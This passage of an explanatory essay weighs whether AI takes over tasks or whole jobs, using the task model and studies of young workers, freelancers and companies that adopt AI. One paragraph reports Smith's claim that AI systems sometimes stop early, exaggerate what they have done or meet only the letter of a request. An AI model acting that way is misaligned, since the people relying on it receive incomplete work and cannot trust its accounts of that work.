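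Narayanan and Kapoor think people will still do much of the prompting and editing however good AI gets. Once AI can make a certain kind of decision cheaply for every company, people move on to harder decisions that still give their company an advantage. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. But AI already does some of the work in the human layers. By Anthropic's figures, it makes about 30% of the planning decisions, and Willison (2026) says it helps him decide and verify, although he thinks his value still depends on how deeply he understands the problem.

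In May 2026, Smith made a broader argument, predicting that people's main job would be to keep AI on task, like a plodding middle manager who makes brilliant engineers fill in their reports. AI systems sometimes stop early, exaggerate what they have done or satisfy only the letter of a request. Smith argued that using another AI to check them doesn't fully solve this, because the checker has its own biases and goals. As AI gets better at producing objectively good work, checking becomes more about whether the work is what somebody wanted, and Smith thinks people will always know better than AI what they want.

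This defends the human ends of the sandwich better than the 2022 essay does, because it doesn't depend on AI being bad at drawing hands or doing arithmetic. The finding that people make things worse when they overrule a better AI also applies less here, because it comes mainly from tasks with a right answer, such as spotting fake reviews, and there is no right answer to what kind of rabbit the artist had in mind. But if the human contribution is knowing what one wants, customers can often provide that themselves without paying anyone, which is Jacobs's objection again. Smith's argument works best inside organisations, where what the company wants is complicated and many people have to agree on it.

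In his *Salarymen* article, Smith described software engineers as mainly checkers and maintainers of AI's code. Two engineers objected in the comments. One said that writing code had always been incidental to defining and solving problems. The other said that nail guns hadn't turned carpenters into checkers of nailed-together wood.

It is harder to take responsibility for work that nobody has read closely. roon predicted that many programmers would soon admit they no longer fully understood the code they were submitting, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI developer predicts programmers will soon "declare bankruptcy"*. He expected this to cause failures that would take longer than usual to track down, but thought people would eventually fix them. Staff throughout OpenAI were already using AI to build software that relied on the company's shared data systems, and the infrastructure team had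 to deal with it when it broke. "Nobody owns it anymore except us," Tang, a member of the team, told the technology publication Every. The team first responded by using more AI, so its engineers now review code and tests written by AI, as well as fixes it proposes.

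## Whether AI has taken over tasks or jobs

Programmers at AI companies have handed the typing of code to AI and kept their jobs, roughly as Smith and roon predicted. One heading in their essay is "AI doesn't take over jobs, it takes over tasks". Smith also likes to say that it's dystopia when robots take half your jobs and utopia when they take "half your job". But automating half of each job can lead to the loss of half the jobs. If AI takes over half the work of each of ten clerks, only enough of the old work remains for five, so their employer can either find new work to fill the gap or keep only five clerks.

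### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, set out the theory that the essay borrowed. They treat the making of any product as a row of tasks. A shirt needs designing, spinning, weaving and dyeing, and also accounting and sales. They number the tasks from N − 1 to N, in an order that puts the ones people are relatively best at near the top. Machines do every task up to a point called I, and people do the rest. In the simplest case each task earns a fixed share of income, so labour's share is the length of the row that people still do:

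labour's share = N − I.

Suppose N is 1 and I is 0.3. People do 70% of the tasks, and if output is worth 100, they earn 70. If machines then take over more tasks and I rises to 0.5, labour's share falls to 50%, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. If output stayed at 100, total pay would drop to 50. But companies automate because it's cheaper, so output grows, and so does demand for people in the remaining tasks, which is the productivity effect. Output has to reach 140 for labour to earn 70 again.

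New tasks lower the output needed to reach the target. If N also rises to 1.1, people gain some tasks at the top of the row and the oldest ones at the bottom disappear. Labour's share recovers to 60% (the reinstatement effect), and output needs to reach only about 117.

| Situation | N | I | Labour's share | Output at which labour earns 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0.3 | 70% | 100 |
| More automation | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 140 |
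| More automation and new tasks | 1.1 | 0.5 | 60% | 117 |

The 70 is everyone's pay added together. This version of the model includes tasks but not jobs, so the 70 could mean the same number of people on the same wages or fewer people on higher wages.

Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service. These are just good enough to replace people but barely cheaper, so they displace workers without raising output much.

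Acemoglu and Restrepo's account of recent American history is less reassuring than Smith and roon's view of history. They estimate that between 1947 and 1987, displacement by automation reduced demand for labour by about 0.48% a year, while reinstatement through new tasks added back 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced demand by 0.70% a year and reinstatement added back only 0.35%. New tasks had therefore stopped keeping up with automation well before generative AI arrived. The figures are approximate because Acemoglu and Restrepo infer them from changes in labour's share of each industry's income, without observing the tasks themselves.

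### Companies that use AI

The best evidence for the essay's claim comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including accounting, journalism, customer support and software development. Humlum and Vestergaard matched the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar people who didn't use them, before and after ChatGPT's release. On average, chatbots made no difference to pay or hours, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%.

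The work itself did change. Most users (85%) put the time they saved into other parts of their jobs. About 8% had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, such as checking AI output, and this rose to about 17% where employers promoted the tools. People who used chatbots were also more likely to change occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to affect average earnings.

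This is close to what Smith and roon described, except for the general rise in wages. But the records stop in December 2024, a year before coding agents worked well. The comparison would also miss any harm that affected users and non-users alike, such as employers everywhere hiring fewer people because they expected AI to improve.

American companies report something similar in the US Census Bureau's regular surveys about AI. In figures that Smith quoted on Labor Day 2026, 44% of firms using AI said it supplemented or enhanced work an employee already did, 10% said it did a task an employee used to do, and 11% said it had introduced a task nobody had been doing. Most firms reported no change in employment, and among the others, increases were more common than decreases. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) put the share of firms using AI to augment tasks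 higher, at 66%, and found that only 2% reported cutting jobs. But it also found that employment tended to fall at firms that had built AI into particular business functions or invested in it for their operations.

These percentages count firms, as Smith acknowledges, so a shop that hires one assistant offsets a bank that cuts a thousand clerks.

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, used spending data instead of survey answers. They matched the AI payments that 21,559 US companies made through Ramp, a corporate card and bill-payment platform, with staff numbers from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Over the two years after adopting AI, the companies that spent most on it per employee had 10.2% more staff than similar companies that hadn't adopted it yet, and 12% more entry-level staff. Lighter users saw no detectable change.

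It's hard to credit AI with all of that. The heavy spenders were small companies, averaging 27 employees, and nearly two thirds were in information, finance or professional and technical services. The gain is statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes many software and media firms. By month 18 it reaches about 32%, at companies that began by spending around $34 a month per employee. A start-up that has just raised money will probably buy AI subscriptions and hire people in the same year. Kharazian and colleagues compare early adopters with later ones to reduce this problem, but that doesn't help if companies tend to adopt AI just as they are about to grow. Smith, whom they thank for feedback, cited the study on Labor Day as some of the clearer evidence for his view.

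He also pointed to software developers and translators. Developers made up a growing share of American employment, even though AI was writing more and more of their code. The number of translators had held steady, although translation is an obvious target for AI. Both are good evidence against the idea that a job disappears once AI can do its main task. But headcounts don't include pay, so a translator who now corrects machine output at half the old rate would still count as one translator.

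Smith also quoted an estimate by The Economist that AI had created around a million American jobs, compared with roughly 200,000 lay-offs attributed to it. Many of the new jobs are in building data centres, which helps electricians, but the essay described a different benefit, that AI would make people more productive in their own work. The lay-off count also leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire because of AI.

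### Fewer openings for the young

Smith (2025) wrote in *Stop pretending you know what AI does to the economy*, published in July, that AI had not yet had a detectable negative effect on the job market, though this might reverse. He wrote in a heading that the story of AI killing jobs for new graduates "probably wasn't real". In August, three Stanford economists published evidence that AI might be reducing employment for new graduates.

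Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, have since extended that study to June 2026. They use payroll records from ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They rank occupations by AI exposure, meaning how much of their work current AI could do or assist with. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two fifths of occupations fell by about 11% after November 2022, while employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

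Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It appears in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where they mostly use it to complement their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. So AI may be substituting for some workers while complementing others, and an average over all workers would hide both effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at the knowledge people learn from textbooks than at what they learn from years of practice.

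They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the update, adds that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how the analysis is set up.

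The main rival explanation is the rise in interest rates in 2022. A review published by Brookings cites research showing that job advertisements for exposed occupations began falling that year, before ChatGPT came out, and calls claims of harm to particular groups of workers "premature". Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) also finds a gap in government records, with employment of 22- to 24-year-olds falling by 12% over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI. Tucker estimates that monetary policy might account for up to a quarter of the relative decline.

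The Danish data make it harder to blame AI directly. Humlum and Vestergaard also saw young people's employment decline in exposed occupations, but the decline was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. If chatbots were already doing the trainees' work, the workplaces using them should have cut back more. Employers who don't use AI much could still be putting off hiring because they expect it to improve. A weak graduate job market unrelated to AI would also produce much the same data.

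### Customer service and freelance work

Customer service comes close to a test of Acemoglu and Restrepo's warning, and the evidence so far is mixed. A review by SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, uses the same payroll records as Brynjolfsson and colleagues. It finds that employment of young customer service representatives has fallen since ChatGPT's release, while employment of older ones has stayed fairly stable or grown. Yet the heavy AI spenders in Kharazian and colleagues' study ended up with 6.3% more customer service staff than similar companies that hadn't adopted AI yet. Both findings can be true because the heavy spenders were mostly small, growing companies, while the payroll sample leans towards larger ones.

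Payroll data leave out freelancers, for whom the distinction between tasks and jobs barely exists. A client who commissions a product description or a picture buys a single task. If AI does it instead, the writer or illustrator loses the commission and has no employer to offer other work. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found that advertisements for easily automated writing and coding work on a large freelancing platform fell by 21% in the eight months after ChatGPT's release, relative to advertisements for work that relies on manual skills. Advertisements for image creation fell by 17% after image generators came out. Because the drops followed the release of particular tools, AI is a more convincing cause here than in the payroll studies. But advertisements on one platform don't show whether the freelancers found clients elsewhere.

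*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens 2026), as summarised in a later paper by Kharazian, Stevens and colleagues, found that companies that had spent heavily on online freelancers before ChatGPT later adopted AI more intensively and cut their freelance spending. For each dollar they cut, they spent about three cents more on AI. They may have stopped wanting some of that work, but where AI did replace a freelancer, it was evidently very cheap.

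Surveys of AI users can easily miss this kind of loss, because the people answering still have their jobs and the contractors who lost work aren't surveyed. In a March 2026 survey by Epoch AI, a research organisation, 27% of employed people who used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks said it had replaced some of their own tasks. In a later Epoch AI survey, 20% of respondents had AI doing at least one task that they used to hand to a coworker or contractor.

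### Weavers and saturated demand

Romero had made this objection in the title of his December 2022 reply, *Generative AI: My Enhancement, Your Replacement*. Smith and roon conceded that some people would lose out. But their forecast concerned most workers, and it can come true even if the losses are concentrated in a few occupations.

One of the essay's readers wrote that replacing tens of thousands of well-paid weavers with tens of thousands of badly paid loom operators was not a wonderful thing for the weavers. A simple count of jobs would not show that harm. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, notes that wages and employment in hand-weaving fell sharply once mechanised looms spread. This is a serious problem for the essay's story about the metalworker. Metalworking survived, but the story leaves out what happened to the people who were good at the old way of working.

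Another reader argued that the outcome depends on whether people want more of what an industry makes. Cheaper production can increase employment if they do, but it leads to job cuts if they already have about as much as they want. If AI lets an illustrator finish ten pictures in the time one used to take, the same number of illustrators can stay busy only if clients want ten times as many pictures. Companies seem to want much more software, which may be why developers have kept their jobs. Automatic checkout, by contrast, doesn't lead people to buy more groceries. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout machines and one person to watch them.

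In the task model, this question becomes whether output can rise from 100 to 140. Across the whole economy it probably can, given time, because when people save money on one thing they spend it on something else, but output in a single occupation may not rise that much.

### Jobs that come apart easily

In the later *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, Smith adopts a theory from the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu that helps explain which jobs are at risk. They distinguish between weakly and strongly bundled jobs. In a weakly bundled job, different people can do the different tasks, so a company can easily give some tasks to AI. In a strongly bundled job, one person has to do all the tasks. The standard example of a strongly bundled job is radiology. AI can do most basic scan reading, but patients need the rest of what a radiologist does, and employment has held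 up.

Weakly bundled jobs don't vanish immediately either. Employment in them starts to fall only when lower prices no longer bring in enough new customers to buy the extra output. This is much the same as the reader's argument about saturated demand, but limited to jobs that are easy to split.

The theory would explain much of the evidence, although none of these employment studies were designed to test it. A freelance commission is a task that the client has already separated from other work. Junior employees often do the tasks that their seniors find easiest to delegate, which are probably also the easiest to give to AI. It is harder to split up the work of an experienced employee who knows the customers and remembers why the last project failed.

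Smith expects companies to hire generalists who fill whatever gaps AI leaves in a given year, much as Japanese firms used to rotate office workers, or salarymen, between departments. These workers would be valuable mainly because they know their own company, so they would find it harder to leave. Getting hired would also be harder, and Smith sees early signs of this in the American job market, where companies neither fire nor hire much. People looking for a first job are not much better off in such a market than if AI had replaced them.

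Tightly bundled tasks protect a worker only until AI can do the whole bundle. Smith accepts this, and opens the article by saying that AI may or may not eventually take over every job people do. By Labor Day he was betting that many occupations would eventually go mostly to AI, and that people would still have plenty to do.
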